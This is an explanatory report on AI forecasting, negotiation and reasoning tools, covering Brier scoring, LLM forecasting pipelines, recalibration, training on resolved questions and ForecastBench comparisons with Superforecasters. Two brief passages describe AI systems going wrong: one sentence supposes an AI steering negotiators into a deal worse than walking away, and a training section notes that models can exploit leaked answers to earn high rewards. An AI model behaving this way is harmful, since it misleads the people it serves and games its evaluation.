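# AI tools for forecasting, negotiation and reasoning in high-stakes decisions

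## What these tools do and how their help is measured

AI tools for forecasting, negotiation and reasoning help people estimate what will happen, reach agreements and think through choices with serious consequences. Most current tools run on large language models, which are programs that learn to read and write ordinary language from very large amounts of text. The people who use the tools make the final decisions. Psychologists, statisticians and economists worked on all three kinds of help for decades before language models existed, and most of the measures used to evaluate the new tools come from that work.

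A health ministry that must decide whether to buy vaccine before anyone has confirmed an outbreak needs forecasting, negotiation and reasoning. It needs to know how likely the disease is to be spreading in the country by, say, 1 March. A system that estimates such probabilities is an AI forecaster. The ministry also needs an agreement, because the manufacturer wants early payment and other countries may want the same doses. Finally, it needs someone to check its reasoning, who might notice that the plan assumes cold storage will be available, or that nobody has worked out the cost of reserving doses without buying them.

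*Human judgement forecasting tournaments* describes two small forecasting contests held without AI during the COVID-19 pandemic. Public health trainees in the English East Midlands gave probabilities for epidemiological and policy events up to three months ahead, and the organisers could score every answer. Nobody has an equally good way to score a negotiated agreement, and reasoning is even harder to score.

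### Scoring a probability

A forecast can be scored only if it includes a number and a date. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) point out in *Forecasting Tournaments* that "might happen" can mean a probability of 0.1 or 0.9 depending on context, and that a forecaster who seems wrong can always claim that the event nearly happened or will still happen.

The usual measure of forecast accuracy is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier published in 1950. For a single question it is (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. If the ministry's forecaster says 0.8 and the outbreak comes, the score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. If it does not come, the score is 0.64. A forecaster who says 0.5 gets 0.25 either way. The score for a set of questions is the average, and lower is better. Some researchers add the squared errors for "happens" and "does not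 happen", which doubles the score. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) uses this version, in which a forecast of 90% scores 0.02 if the event happens and 1.62 if it does not. This report halves that paper's scores to fit the scale from 0 to 1.

Squaring the error gives forecasters a reason to report the probability they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of an outbreak is 0.7. If she reports p, her expected score is 0.7(1 − p)² + 0.3p², which simplifies to (p − 0.7)² + 0.21. Lower scores are better, and she gets the lowest expected score, 0.21, only by reporting 0.7. Reporting 1.0 would raise it to 0.30, and reporting 0.5 would raise it to 0.25. If the score were instead the plain distance between forecast and outcome, her expected score would be 0.7 − 0.4p, and she would do best by reporting 1.0.

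A scoring rule is "strictly proper" if a forecaster can get her best expected score only by reporting the probabilities she believes. Gneiting and Raftery (2005) give the general theory in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, and warn that intuitively appealing rules can lack this property. The Brier score and the logarithmic rule are among those that have it, and the logarithmic rule penalizes extreme overconfidence more harshly. The incentive to report honestly assumes that the forecaster cares about her expected score, and someone who only wants to come first in a contest may do better with a bold guess.

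A single average score does not distinguish between two forecasting skills, calibration and resolution. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a calibrated forecaster calls events 80% likely, about 80% of them occur. Resolution is the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones.

- Anna says 0.5 every time. Her calibration is perfect and her resolution is zero. She scores 0.25.
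- Ben says 0.8 on 50 questions, of which 40 happen, and 0.2 on the rest, of which 10 happen. He is calibrated too, but he has sorted the questions, and he scores 0.16.
- Carla sorts them exactly as Ben does but says 0.95 and 0.05. Her overconfidence costs her, and she scores about 0.18.

Carla's fault is easier to repair than Anna's, because someone who knows Carla's record can shrink her numbers towards the middle, while no such adjustment would improve Anna's. The Brier score equals calibration error, minus resolution, plus a term for the variability of the events themselves, which has nothing to do with skill. Mellers and colleagues give the example of rain, which is harder to predict in Philadelphia than in Tucson because Philadelphia's weather varies more. A Brier score therefore means little on its own. As Gneiting and Raftery stress, scores are directly comparable only when the forecasters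 faced exactly the same set of questions. A system that scores 0.10 on easy questions may be worse than one that scores 0.18 on hard ones.

### Scoring a bargain

Suppose the ministry and a manufacturer have agreed on a price but still have to settle when the doses arrive and when the ministry pays. The table shows how many points each outcome is worth to each side, with a point worth the same amount of money to both.

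| Issue | Outcome | Ministry | Manufacturer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Delivery | Within one month | 60 | 0 |
| Delivery | After three months | 0 | 20 |
| Payment | In advance | 0 | 60 |
| Payment | On delivery | 20 | 0 |

The ministry could get a deal worth 30 points from another supplier, and the manufacturer could get one worth 25 from another buyer. These are their reservation values, the least a deal can be worth to each side before it would walk away.

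An obvious compromise is to meet halfway on both issues, with delivery after two months and half the money in advance. If halfway outcomes are worth half the points, the ministry gets 30 + 10 = 40 and the manufacturer gets 10 + 30 = 40. Each side does better than its alternative, so both could sign. The joint surplus, or total gain over no deal, is 80 − 55 = 25.

But the ministry cares three times as much about delivery as about payment, and the manufacturer has the opposite priorities. If the manufacturer delivers the doses within a month and the ministry pays in advance, each side fully concedes the issue it cares less about and gets what it wants on the other. Each side then gets 60, and the joint surplus rises to 65.

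The halfway deal was therefore not Pareto-efficient, because a different deal helped one party without hurting the other, and in this case helped both. The trade is Pareto-efficient, but so is early delivery with payment on delivery, which gives the ministry 80 points and the manufacturer none, and which the manufacturer would refuse. Efficiency alone does not determine how the benefits are divided, so game theorists have proposed rules for choosing among efficient deals. *Individual Negotiation Support in Group DSS* (Srikanth and Jarke, 1986) traces the best-known rule to John Nash. It picks the deal with the largest product of the two sides' utilities, which in this bargain is again the trade, at 60 × 60.

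Payoffs like these let an experimenter score a negotiation almost as exactly as a forecast. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), groups of three people traded coloured chips to which the experimenters had assigned private values. The experimenters therefore knew the highest possible surplus and could express a group's performance as a share of it. By this measure, the halfway vaccine deal would score 25 out of 65, or 38%.

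Outside the laboratory, no one assigns the payoffs. Parties conceal their reservation values, and they often negotiate over which issues to include, as Srikanth and Jarke note. Counting signed agreements is a poor substitute for knowing the payoffs. If another buyer had offered the manufacturer 75 points, no deal in the table would have satisfied both sides, and an AI that steered them into signing would have left at least one of them worse off than with no deal.

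### Why reasoning is harder to score

Often there is no ground truth, meaning no independent answer to check a tool's output against. For example, the claim "this plan neglects cold storage" can't be scored as 1 or 0 on a set date. A ministry may fix the storage and never learn whether it would have failed.

The outcome of a decision is also a weak guide to whether it was sound. Suppose the chance of an outbreak is 20%, a vaccine costs 10 million, and having it ready would avert losses of 100 million. Buying the vaccine is right because the expected saving of 20 million exceeds the cost. But there is an 80% chance that no outbreak occurs and the doses expire, so an auditor who judged such purchases by their results would wrongly condemn most of them.

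Forecasters have the same problem with any single question. In September 2011, a tournament asked whether government forces would be involved in a lethal confrontation in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. The best forecasters started at roughly 20%, the base rate for a four-month period, and lowered their estimates as weeks passed without an incident. On 11 December, a Chinese fisherman fatally stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer with a piece of broken glass. Mellers and colleagues report that trained teams scored an average of 0.72 on the question (lower is better), worse than the average of about 0.66 for untrained people working alone, though it is hard to say what the teams did wrong.

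Luck largely averages out over a hundred forecasting questions, but a ministry makes too few vaccine purchases for that to happen. Testing a reasoning tool therefore requires either a task with a known answer, which ministries rarely face, or a judge whose opinion is open to dispute.

### From decision rooms to language models

Computer support for group decisions dates from the 1980s. In *A Foundation for the Study of Group Decision Support Systems*, DeSanctis and Gallupe (1987) defined such a system as a combination of communication, computing and decision support for groups working on unstructured problems. They distinguished three levels by how far the system intervenes in the group's process. Negotiation support developed in the same period. At New York University, Srikanth and Jarke worked on MEDIATOR, a system that combined knowledge sharing for the cooperative part of a group's work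 with negotiation support for the part where interests conflict. In *A Theoretical Perspective of Negotiation Support Systems*, Lim and Benbasat (1992) described the typical design as a separate decision aid for each party, with an electronic channel between them.

INSPIRE, which went online in 1996, was one of the better negotiation support systems of its generation. *Supporting International Negotiation with a WWW-Based System* (Kersten and Noronha, 1997) describes how it worked. Each user rated the issues, then the options within each issue, then a few complete packages. The program used these ratings to estimate the user's utility function and score every offer. Once the two sides had agreed, it checked whether the deal was Pareto efficient and, if it wasn't, showed them packages that were better for at least one side and worse for neither.

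The developers also noticed that some users kept revising their stated preferences, apparently to get a graph showing a high score. This is a problem for measuring negotiation tools by their users' own ratings, because the ratings can rise while the deal stays the same. Over 300 people in several countries used the site in its first eight months, but Kersten and Noronha conceded that negotiation support systems in general were rarely used in real negotiations.

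Forecasting developed differently, through competition. In 2005 the psychologist Philip Tetlock reported on about 29,000 predictions by 284 experts, who were overconfident and had difficulty beating even simple statistical models. From 2011, IARPA, the research arm of the US intelligence community, funded five university groups to compete at predicting geopolitical events and measured their accuracy with the Brier score. The Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won. It randomly assigned its volunteers to different conditions to see what helped. A training module of about 45 minutes on base rates and common biases improved accuracy for the rest of the year, and working in teams also improved accuracy.

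After the first year, the project put its 60 most accurate forecasters, the top 2%, in five teams of twelve. They remained accurate in the second year, though some of the experts the project consulted had put their earlier results down to luck and expected them to do worse. That year, these Superforecasters averaged 0.125 in the first week of a question, against 0.20 for trained members of ordinary teams and 0.23 for untrained people working alone. In the last week, the averages were 0.035, 0.08 and 0.13.

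The role of talent in the Superforecasters' performance is less clear than their label suggests. They made 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.6 for members of ordinary teams. All the top scorers were put into elite teams, so no equally good forecasters remained outside them for comparison. Mellers and colleagues (2015) call the Superforecasters "partly discovered and partly created" in *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions*, which seems fair.

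Software improved the forecasts even in this contest of human judgement. Tetlock and colleagues estimated that recruitment, training and better working conditions each brought a gain of roughly 10%, while the statistical method for combining forecasts brought a gain of 35% over a plain average. This method pushed the pooled probability further towards 0 or 1.

Language models widened the range of material a program can work with. Computers had long made forecasts in narrow fields such as the weather. According to a Hindustan Times report of September 2026, the new AI forecasters do not need training on data about the particular question. They read the news much as a person would and can give their reasons in words. Language models also changed negotiation tools. INSPIRE needed its users to fill in ratings, but a language model can take part in the conversation.

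### Support and automation

In decision support, a system supplies a forecast, a proposal or a criticism, and a person with authority then makes the decision. In automated decision-making, the system's output takes effect without a person deciding. Officials who look at a forecast of 0.3 and then choose whether to order vaccine are using decision support. If software instead places the order whenever the forecast reaches 0.3, the decision is automated, even though the forecast may be the same.

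Zhu and colleagues draw on a 1978 scale of automation to distinguish three roles short of full automation. An adviser proposes moves that the person may reject, a coach comments on the person's own moves, and a delegate acts for the person. Delegation is close to full automation, although somebody chose to hand over the task. An official who approves every recommendation without reading it has little more control than one who delegates openly.

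A fair test of an automated system mostly measures the quality of its output, while a fair test of decision support compares people who have the tool with similar people who don't. Even an AI forecaster with an excellent Brier score adds nothing to the vaccine decision if the officials ignore it.

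## How an AI system turns a question into a probability

Most AI forecasters are ordinary language models inside a scaffold, a program that gives the model its instructions, runs its searches and collects its answers. A scaffold can be very small. In spring 2026 the forecasting platform Metaculus compared 65 bots in FutureEval, its series of tournaments for AI forecasters. The bots differed in their models or news sources, but all used the same short prompt. Larger systems add steps before and after the prompt. The example below follows the health ministry's concern about an outbreak through all of these steps, using invented numbers.

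### Fixing the question and finding evidence

The ministry wants to know whether the disease will be spreading in the country by 1 March. That question is too vague to score, so the first step is to give it a source, a threshold and a deadline: before 1 March, will the national laboratory's website report at least three confirmed cases in people who had not been abroad in the previous three weeks?

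Small differences in wording can change the answer. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the blogger Scott Alexander asked a commercial AI forecaster whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. It returned 7% after five minutes, with 212 sources, for $8. A human Superforecaster gave him 5 to 10%, depending on how she read an ambiguity in the question. Misreading a question can also cause much larger errors. When Metaculus collected advice from 37 bot makers in spring 2026, one theme was that misunderstood resolution criteria (the rules for what counts as yes) cause the worst misses.

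Next, the model breaks the question into narrower ones, such as how many cases neighbouring countries have and how long the laboratory takes to confirm a sample. Each becomes a search query. Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) added this step in *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* because a model that searched directly for an election forecast looked only for polls. With sub-questions, it also looked up campaign finances and economic indicators. If the model doesn't generate a sub-question about border traffic, later steps are unlikely to supply that information.

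The search step takes in queries and returns dated evidence, usually as summaries. Early systems sent all their queries at once. *One Shot Is Not Enough*, written by a bot maker, illustrates the problem with a question about whether the US Supreme Court would agree to hear at least ten new cases before 1 May 2026. A good forecaster would open the court's official lists, work backwards year by year, notice that the court takes cases in a seasonal pattern, and arrive at perhaps 10 to 15%. The bot could not do this because it had to write every query before it had read anything. Newer systems let the model read one result before choosing the next search. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes a system that also keeps a structured record of its current beliefs as it searches, and reports that this record was nearly as valuable as web search.

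A common error at this stage is to treat an open question as settled. For example, a model might find a headline about a confirmed outbreak, miss that it refers to last winter, and return 0.99. Metaculus tries to prevent this by stating in its prompt that the question's criteria "have not yet been satisfied".

The system also needs a base rate. Suppose the disease spread into the country in 6 of the past 20 winters, which gives 30% for the three months from December to February. If December has passed without local cases and each month carries the same risk, the chance for the remaining two months is 1 − 0.7^(2/3), or about 21%. A model that still uses 30% will start with too high an estimate.

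Unit errors can do more damage. If a neighbouring country of 10 million people reports 4 cases per 100,000 and the model reads this as 4 cases, its count is too low by a factor of 100. In May 2026 Metaculus published a synthesis of eleven of its own analyses, which reports that nostreambot, a leading open-source bot, lost 80 points on a single question because of a bug in its units. Metaculus awards these points for doing better than other entrants on the same question, and the winner of the spring 2026 tournament averaged about 19.

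### Turning several forecasts into one

Once the model has its evidence, it writes a forecast, which consists of a probability and the reasons for it. Metaculus prompts the model to note the time left, the outcome if nothing changes, one scenario that would make the answer no and one that would make it yes, and to keep in mind that the world mostly changes slowly. A second run may give quite a different number, because language models choose their words partly at random and their searches can differ. Most systems therefore run the question several times and average the results.

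Averaging helps only to the extent that the forecasts differ. Suppose two runs give 0.5 and 0.9 and the event happens. Their Brier scores are 0.25 and 0.01, an average of 0.13, while their mean forecast of 0.7 scores 0.09. If both runs had given 0.7, averaging would not have improved the score. In general, the Brier score of the mean forecast equals the average score of the individual forecasts minus the variance of the forecasts.

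Averaging forecasts from several runs reduces error less when the runs tend to make the same mistakes. Let σ be the typical error of one forecast, ρ the correlation between the errors of any two, and n the number of forecasts. If the errors have no bias in either direction, the average squared error of the mean forecast over many questions is σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n). With a typical error of 0.15 and no correlation, the mean of ten forecasts is typically off by about 0.05. With a correlation of 0.8, it is off by about 0.14, and even a million runs would not bring it below 0.13.

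If ten runs of one model all find the same misleading article, they are likely to make similar errors, and averaging them will help little. Some developers therefore mix models from different companies. Nostreambot, for example, includes xAI's Grok because Grok's errors correlate weakly with those of the other models. But adding weaker forecasters eventually makes the average worse. When Metaculus pooled the best bots of its spring 2026 tournament, teams of two to ten bots did somewhat better than the top bot alone, and accuracy fell as the teams grew beyond ten.

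An average also gives a mistaken forecast the same weight as a good one. Suppose nine runs on the outbreak average 0.30, and the tenth gives 0.80 because it counted infected travellers as local cases, which raises the mean to 0.35. Some systems pass all ten explanations to a supervisor, which is another call to a language model. The supervisor finds the disagreement, looks up where the patients caught the disease, and brings the forecast back to 0.30.

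That extra search made a difference in *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025). The first supervisor tried there only read the explanations and then gave its own number. It put too much weight on outliers and scored 0.1168, worse than the 0.1140 of a plain mean. A supervisor that could search, and that replaced the mean only when it had high confidence in the change, scored 0.1125.

### Recalibration and caps

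Language models tend to hedge. Alur and colleagues give the example of a model asked to forecast whether the swimmer César Cielo would still hold the 50-metre freestyle world record a month later. The model's reasoning put the record's chance of surviving any given week above 99%, but it then lowered its forecast from 98% to 97% to allow for unknowns. The researchers suspect that this tendency comes from a stage of training that uses people's ratings of a model's answers.

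Platt scaling, or logistic recalibration, corrects a habit like this after the model has finished. It first converts the probability p into log-odds, L = ln(p/(1 − p)), which are 0 at p = 0.5 and grow without limit as p approaches 1. It then stretches or shifts them and converts back:

p′ = 1/(1 + e^−(aL + b))

Developers usually choose a and b to give the best scores on past questions. When b = 0, setting a above 1 pushes forecasts away from 0.5, and setting it below 1 pulls them towards 0.5. Setting a to about 0.47 would move the forecasts of Carla, the overconfident forecaster in the previous section, from 0.95 to 0.80 and from 0.05 to 0.20, which are the numbers Ben gave.

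The AIA Forecaster uses b = 0 and a = √3 (about 1.73), a value from earlier theoretical work. The outbreak forecast of 0.30 has log-odds of ln(0.30/0.70) = −0.847. Multiplying by 1.73 gives −1.47, which converts back to a probability of 0.19. If the ministry had a rule to order vaccine whenever the forecast reached 0.30, it would order on the original forecast but not on the recalibrated one.

Whether this step helps depends on the system. Metaculus recalibrated bots' forecasts from two of its quarterly tournaments and improved their Brier scores on binary (yes-or-no) questions by an average of 0.016. Halawi and colleagues found that their system was already well calibrated and that standard corrections did not improve it. The settings also matter, since Alur and colleagues got a Brier score of 0.1076 with the parameter a fixed at √3 but a worse score of 0.1104 when they fitted the correction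 to an older set of questions. Platt scaling also worsens any forecast on the wrong side of 0.5, because it pushes the forecast further in the wrong direction.

Some systems also cap the final probability, for example by keeping every forecast between 0.05 and 0.95. Recalibration corrects forecasts that are generally too close to 0.5, while a cap limits the damage when a system misreads the question and gives the wrong answer a probability near 1. Raising a forecast from 0.95 to 0.99 improves the Brier score by 0.0024 if the event happens and worsens it by 0.0776 if it doesn't, so the higher forecast improves the average score only if such events happen more than 97% of the time.

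### Three systems

Halawi and colleagues' 2024 system already had most of these steps. It searched news archives, used a cheaper model to discard irrelevant articles, and gave summaries of the 15 most relevant to the forecasting models. The prompt had each model argue for both outcomes, weigh the arguments, check its answer for overconfidence, and compare it with base rates. The system made six forecasts and combined them with a trimmed mean, which reduces the influence of extreme values.

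Three of the six forecasts came from a version of GPT-4 with extra training. To train it, Halawi and colleagues ran the system on older questions and kept the explanations that led to better forecasts than the human crowd's. They threw out forecasts more than 0.15 away from the crowd's, because training on extreme forecasts that happened to be right could have made the model overconfident.

The system was tested on 914 questions that forecasting platforms had published after the models' training data ended. It scored 0.179 (lower is better), compared with 0.149 for the crowd and 0.208 for the best model without news. The system scored 0.186 without the extra training, and 0.206 without either the extra training or the news. Reading the news therefore accounted for about three quarters of the combined gain.

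Alur and colleagues built the AIA Forecaster at the investment firm Bridgewater. Ten agents research a question independently. Each is a separate run of a language model that chooses its own searches. A supervisor then reconciles their forecasts, and Platt scaling adjusts the result. The team tested the system's parts on questions from ForecastBench, a public benchmark that the Forecasting Research Institute runs.

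| Change | Brier score before | Brier score after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Add repeated search | 0.1230 | 0.1140 |
| Average ten forecasts instead of using one | 0.1182 | 0.1140 |
| Add a supervisor that can search | 0.1140 | 0.1125 |
| Add Platt scaling to the average | 0.1140 | 0.1076 |

The search method affected the score as much as whether the system searched at all. With the weaker of two search providers and queries fixed in advance, the system scored 0.1217, hardly better than with no search. Letting the agents choose each query after reading the previous result improved the score with both providers. Alur and colleagues think this explains why earlier researchers had found no benefit from search. The supervisor, the most elaborate part of the system, produced the smallest gain in the table.

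In a backtest on 498 ForecastBench questions, the full system scored 0.1076 and the median forecast of Superforecasters scored 0.1110. Lower scores are better, but chance could explain this difference. The system did less well on 1,610 harder questions from a prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price works as a probability. The system scored 0.1258 and the market price scored 0.1106. A mixture of the two, with about a third of the weight on the AI, scored 0.106, so the system's forecasts contained some information that the market price did not.

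Search engines can leak answers into a backtest, so the team also ran the system in August 2025 on markets that were still open. On the 64 that closed by 26 August, it scored 0.1002 against 0.1111 for the market price, but that is too few markets to show which was more accurate. The benefit of search was much clearer. Without it, the system scored 0.3609, far worse than answering 0.5 every time. Search mattered much more here than on ForecastBench, probably because these markets closed within days and the model's training data was more than a year old.

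Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds describe Cassi AI's pipeline, as the company explained it to them, in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*. The system writes sub-questions and queries, retrieves recent material and filters it for relevance. Two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-5, then make forecasts, and another language model analyses their reasoning and produces the final number. Cassi leaves out recalibration because it finds current models already broadly well calibrated. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, Cassi led the benchmark in July 2026 with much the same architecture, after improving how the system gathers and organises information.

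For questions from prediction platforms, Cassi's system also compares its forecast with the market price. If the two are far apart, a language model reviews the forecast and may change it. This step improved the Brier score by nearly 0.01. Alur and colleagues saw a similar gain when they showed their system market prices. Scores achieved with market prices overstate how well these systems would do on a question like the ministry's, which probably has no market.

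xAI tied with Cassi in the earlier round with hardly any scaffold. It gave an early version of Grok 4.20 the question and its usual search and programming tools, collected eight forecasts and averaged them. A sufficiently capable model may do much of the work of sub-questions and repeated search without explicit instructions.

### Which parts matter most

Metaculus's synthesis identifies the base model as the most important factor in a bot's performance. In the first four tournaments, simple bots that used frontier models (the most capable available) finished in the top five. In spring 2025, the Metaculus bots did one internet search, ran one simple prompt five times and combined the answers. Metaculus also tried improving prompts automatically, but this did not make a weaker model perform as well as a frontier one.

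By the autumn of 2025 nearly everyone was using a frontier model, and differences between scaffolds began to show. The top five bots with elaborate scaffolds beat the simple version by 5 to 11 points per question. Simple bots were gaining about 0.9 points a month from better models, so Metaculus estimates that good scaffolding is worth about nine months of model progress, though the range is about 6 to 12 months. The estimate may be too high, because Metaculus picked these five bots after seeing the results and some of their lead was probably luck. Still, in spring 2026 none of Metaculus's simple bots reached the top ten, for the first time.

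Much of the more detailed advice comes from a survey after the autumn tournament. Metaculus received answers from 39 developers, 29 of whom had won prizes. The winners' bots called a language model about 28 times per question, compared with 7 times for the other bots. Bots with more research sources tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.42). Among the winners, bots that capped their forecasts (0.48) or calculated base rates rigorously (0.38) also tended to score higher.

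These correlations don't show that a bot would improve by making more calls. A developer who pays for 28 calls may also spend more time looking for bugs. With only ten non-winners and many features to compare, some of the correlations probably arose by chance. In the next survey, which covered 48 bots in spring 2026, Metaculus found a much weaker correlation between calls per question and score (0.20, not statistically significant).

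The evidence on search providers is also mixed. Alur and colleagues consistently did better with one of their two providers, while Metaculus found no provider with a lasting advantage over three tournaments. In spring 2026, eleven Metaculus bots used the same model with different search set-ups and scored about the same. The Alur and Metaculus results may be compatible, since the scores for Alur and colleagues' two providers differed by only about 0.004 with repeated search, and a difference that small could easily go undetected in a tournament of 300 questions.

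### Training on resolved questions

Developers can also train the underlying model to forecast. Once a question resolves, its outcome serves as a training label, so nobody has to grade the model's forecasts by hand. Xu et al. (2026) point out in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* that real-world events keep producing these labels automatically.

The usual training method is reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards some of the model's attempts more than others. *FutureWorld* (2026) uses the negative Brier score, −(p − o)², as the reward, where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The reward is −1 if the model fails to give a valid probability. Suppose four attempts at the outbreak question give 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and the outbreak happens. The rewards are −0.64, −0.36, −0.16 and −0.04, with an average of −0.30. Training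 then makes the reasoning and searches behind the last two attempts, which scored above average, more likely and those behind the first two less likely.

A simpler reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one would teach the model to exaggerate its confidence, just as people would learn to exaggerate theirs if they were scored by the absolute difference between forecast and outcome. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) gives this as a reason to expect overconfidence from models trained only on whether their answers are right or wrong.

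Any strictly proper score avoids this in theory, but the choice among them still affects the result. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compares five of them as rewards for the same model, on the same questions and with the same amount of training. The model trained on the Brier score got the best Brier score, while the one trained on the logarithmic score was best calibrated.

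On hard questions that ask for a name or a number instead of yes or no, a reward based on the Brier score does little to encourage better answers, because a model with little confidence in any answer earns almost the same reward whether its guess is right or wrong. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) therefore adds a reward for accuracy. With both rewards, a small model trained on about 50,000 questions gave more correct answers than with the Brier reward alone, and its Brier score was no worse.

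Each outcome is a noisy training signal. If the outbreak had only a 20% chance of happening but happened anyway, the training step above moved the model in the wrong direction. Such errors should largely cancel out over thousands of questions, but Xu et al. warn that rewarding a model for a single outcome can also teach it to reason backwards from whatever happened to an explanation.

Training also goes wrong if the model can find out the answer. The outcome may be in its original training text or in a web page updated after the event. The model then gets the highest reward by recalling or finding the answer and giving it a probability of 0.99, and may learn little about weighing incomplete evidence. It could then be just as confident about questions that nobody can answer yet. *AlphaBet* (2026) proves that honest forecasting maximises the reward, but the proof assumes that the model has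 no information about the outcome from after the forecast date.

Developers therefore need a strict cutoff. They choose questions that resolved after the model's original training data ended and restrict its searches to material from before the forecast date. For the 50,000-question model, the news cutoff was a month before each question resolved. *FutureWorld* avoids the problem by having the model forecast open questions and rewarding it once the answers are known, though training must then wait for events to happen.

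Companies also use resolved questions to test changes to their scaffolds. FutureSearch, the start-up whose forecaster Alexander tried, has a set of 1,907 questions, each with tens of thousands of web pages that it saved before the question resolved. Its *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026) claims that the company's bot was first of 163 in Metaculus's summer tournament at the time of writing, and that the company did most of the work behind its rankings on such questions. Outsiders can check the ranking against Metaculus's leaderboard, but not the company's account of what produced it. Claims about trading profits are even harder to assess, because founders whose bots lost money have less reason to talk about it. One start-up founder told Alexander that an AI forecaster had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi.

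## How accurate AI forecasts are against people and markets

On questions that resolve within a few months, the best AI forecasters are now roughly as accurate as the best human ones. In the most recent contest, in summer 2026, ten professional forecasters beat a team of ten bots by a margin so small that chance could easily explain it. Whether any AI can reliably beat the price on a prediction market is less clear. These findings come mostly from live tests, in which everyone forecast before anyone knew the outcome. The researchers who announced as early as 2024 that AI had overtaken human forecasters relied on backtests, which are easy to get wrong.

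### How answers leak into backtests

Phan and colleagues made one of those early claims. Their language model, which had a search engine, scored 0.0999 on 177 resolved Metaculus questions, against 0.0952 for the human crowd (lower is better). It beat the crowd only after Platt scaling, a correction that nobody applied to the crowd's forecasts, improved its score to 0.0934. In September 2024 Danny Halawi, whose own system came out that year, reported informally that the result did not hold on a different set of questions.

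Leaked answers are a plausible explanation, because the usual date cutoffs can let them through. Developers rely on the stated end date of a model's training data, but *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) warns that these dates can mislead. A search engine that filters for pages from before, say, 1 March relies on the date it has recorded for each page, which may be wrong.

A small amount of leakage could have produced the reported lead. The gap of 0.0018 per question adds up to about 0.32 over 177 questions. If the system would otherwise have averaged about 0.095 per question, finding the answers to three or four questions would have been enough to account for the gap. No one has shown that this happened, but the test could not rule it out.

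By the same arithmetic, the AIA Forecaster's small lead over the Superforecasters in its backtest could be explained if it had found about 15 answers in its search results. Alur and colleagues checked for such leaks and found them in 1.65% of search results. The share of questions affected could be higher, because the system reads many results for each question.

### How ForecastBench works

The Forecasting Research Institute avoids the problem by asking only about events that haven't happened yet. It releases a new round of ForecastBench questions every two weeks and scores the forecasts as the answers come in. Many of the details below come from *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's published code and data.

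Each round has 500 questions, half of them dataset questions and half market questions. A program writes the dataset questions from templates and public data series, such as share prices, economic statistics and records of armed conflict. A typical question is whether a share price will be higher on a certain date than it is now. Market questions come from the forecasting platforms Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative, and cover a wider range of events. Forecasters see the platform's probability for each market question, recorded ten days before their forecasts are due. In this section, "market price" means that probability, even on platforms where nobody trades for money.

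A system that enters in 2026 answers different questions from one that entered in 2024, so their raw Brier scores are not comparable. The institute therefore adjusts each score for the question's difficulty. For market questions in the main ranking, it subtracts the Brier score of the market price on the day the forecasts were due. Suppose the price was 0.80, a forecaster said 0.90 and the event happened. The price's Brier score is 0.04 and the forecaster's is 0.01, so the adjusted score is −0.03. A negative score means the forecaster beat the price. Dataset questions have no price, so the institute estimates their difficulty from how well other forecasters did on them.

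The human benchmark comes from 39 Superforecasters who answered one round of questions on 21 July 2024. They clearly outperformed the best language model at the time, and Karger and colleagues put the probability of such a lead arising by chance below 0.001. On the 57 market questions that had resolved by August 2026, the Superforecasters' median forecast scored 0.0830 and the market price scored 0.1003, which gives an adjusted score of −0.0173.

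Since March 2026 the institute has published these results as a Brier Index. According to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, the index runs from 0 to 100%, with 50% for someone who always says 0.5 and 100% for perfect foresight. For market questions, the calculation adds the average difficulty of all market questions, C, back to the adjusted score, d:

Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √(d + C))

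In August 2026, C was 0.0769, so the Superforecasters' index was 100 × (1 − √0.0596), or about 75.6. The index had fallen from 80.3 in April, although their forecasts had not changed, because C rose by more than a third as harder questions entered the pool. Index values from different months are not comparable, but the ranking on any one day is unaffected.

### The July 2026 parity claim

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that several AI systems had probably reached parity with Superforecasters. It tested whether the gap between each system's overall score and the Superforecasters' score was larger than chance would explain. The p-value was 0.41 for Cassi's system, 0.16 and 0.15 for two entries from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. A p-value of 0.41 means that if Cassi's system and the Superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap at least as large as the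 one observed would occur 41% of the time.

These results do not show that the systems and the Superforecasters are equally accurate, because the comparison has little human data, and a test with little data often fails to detect a real difference. Dataset and market questions each count for half of the overall score, so half of the Superforecasters' result depends on 57 market questions.

On market questions alone, Cassi's system was the first AI system to rank above the Superforecasters' median. An anonymous entry also ranked above the median. The institute considers Cassi's result significant because market questions often call for judgement about one-off events, while dataset questions reward looking up figures and calculating base rates. Cassi's lead over the median was small, at about one point on the Brier Index in August. Dominus estimates that Cassi's system beat the market price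 by between 0.006 and 0.040 and the Superforecasters beat it by between 0.002 and 0.035, so the two ranges overlap almost completely.

The evidence is stronger for dataset questions. AI systems caught up with the Superforecasters on these questions in May, and by July, 17 entries ranked above them on the institute's preliminary leaderboard, which covers only dataset questions. Luck might explain one or two of those entries, but it is unlikely to explain all 17, even if some share the same underlying models.

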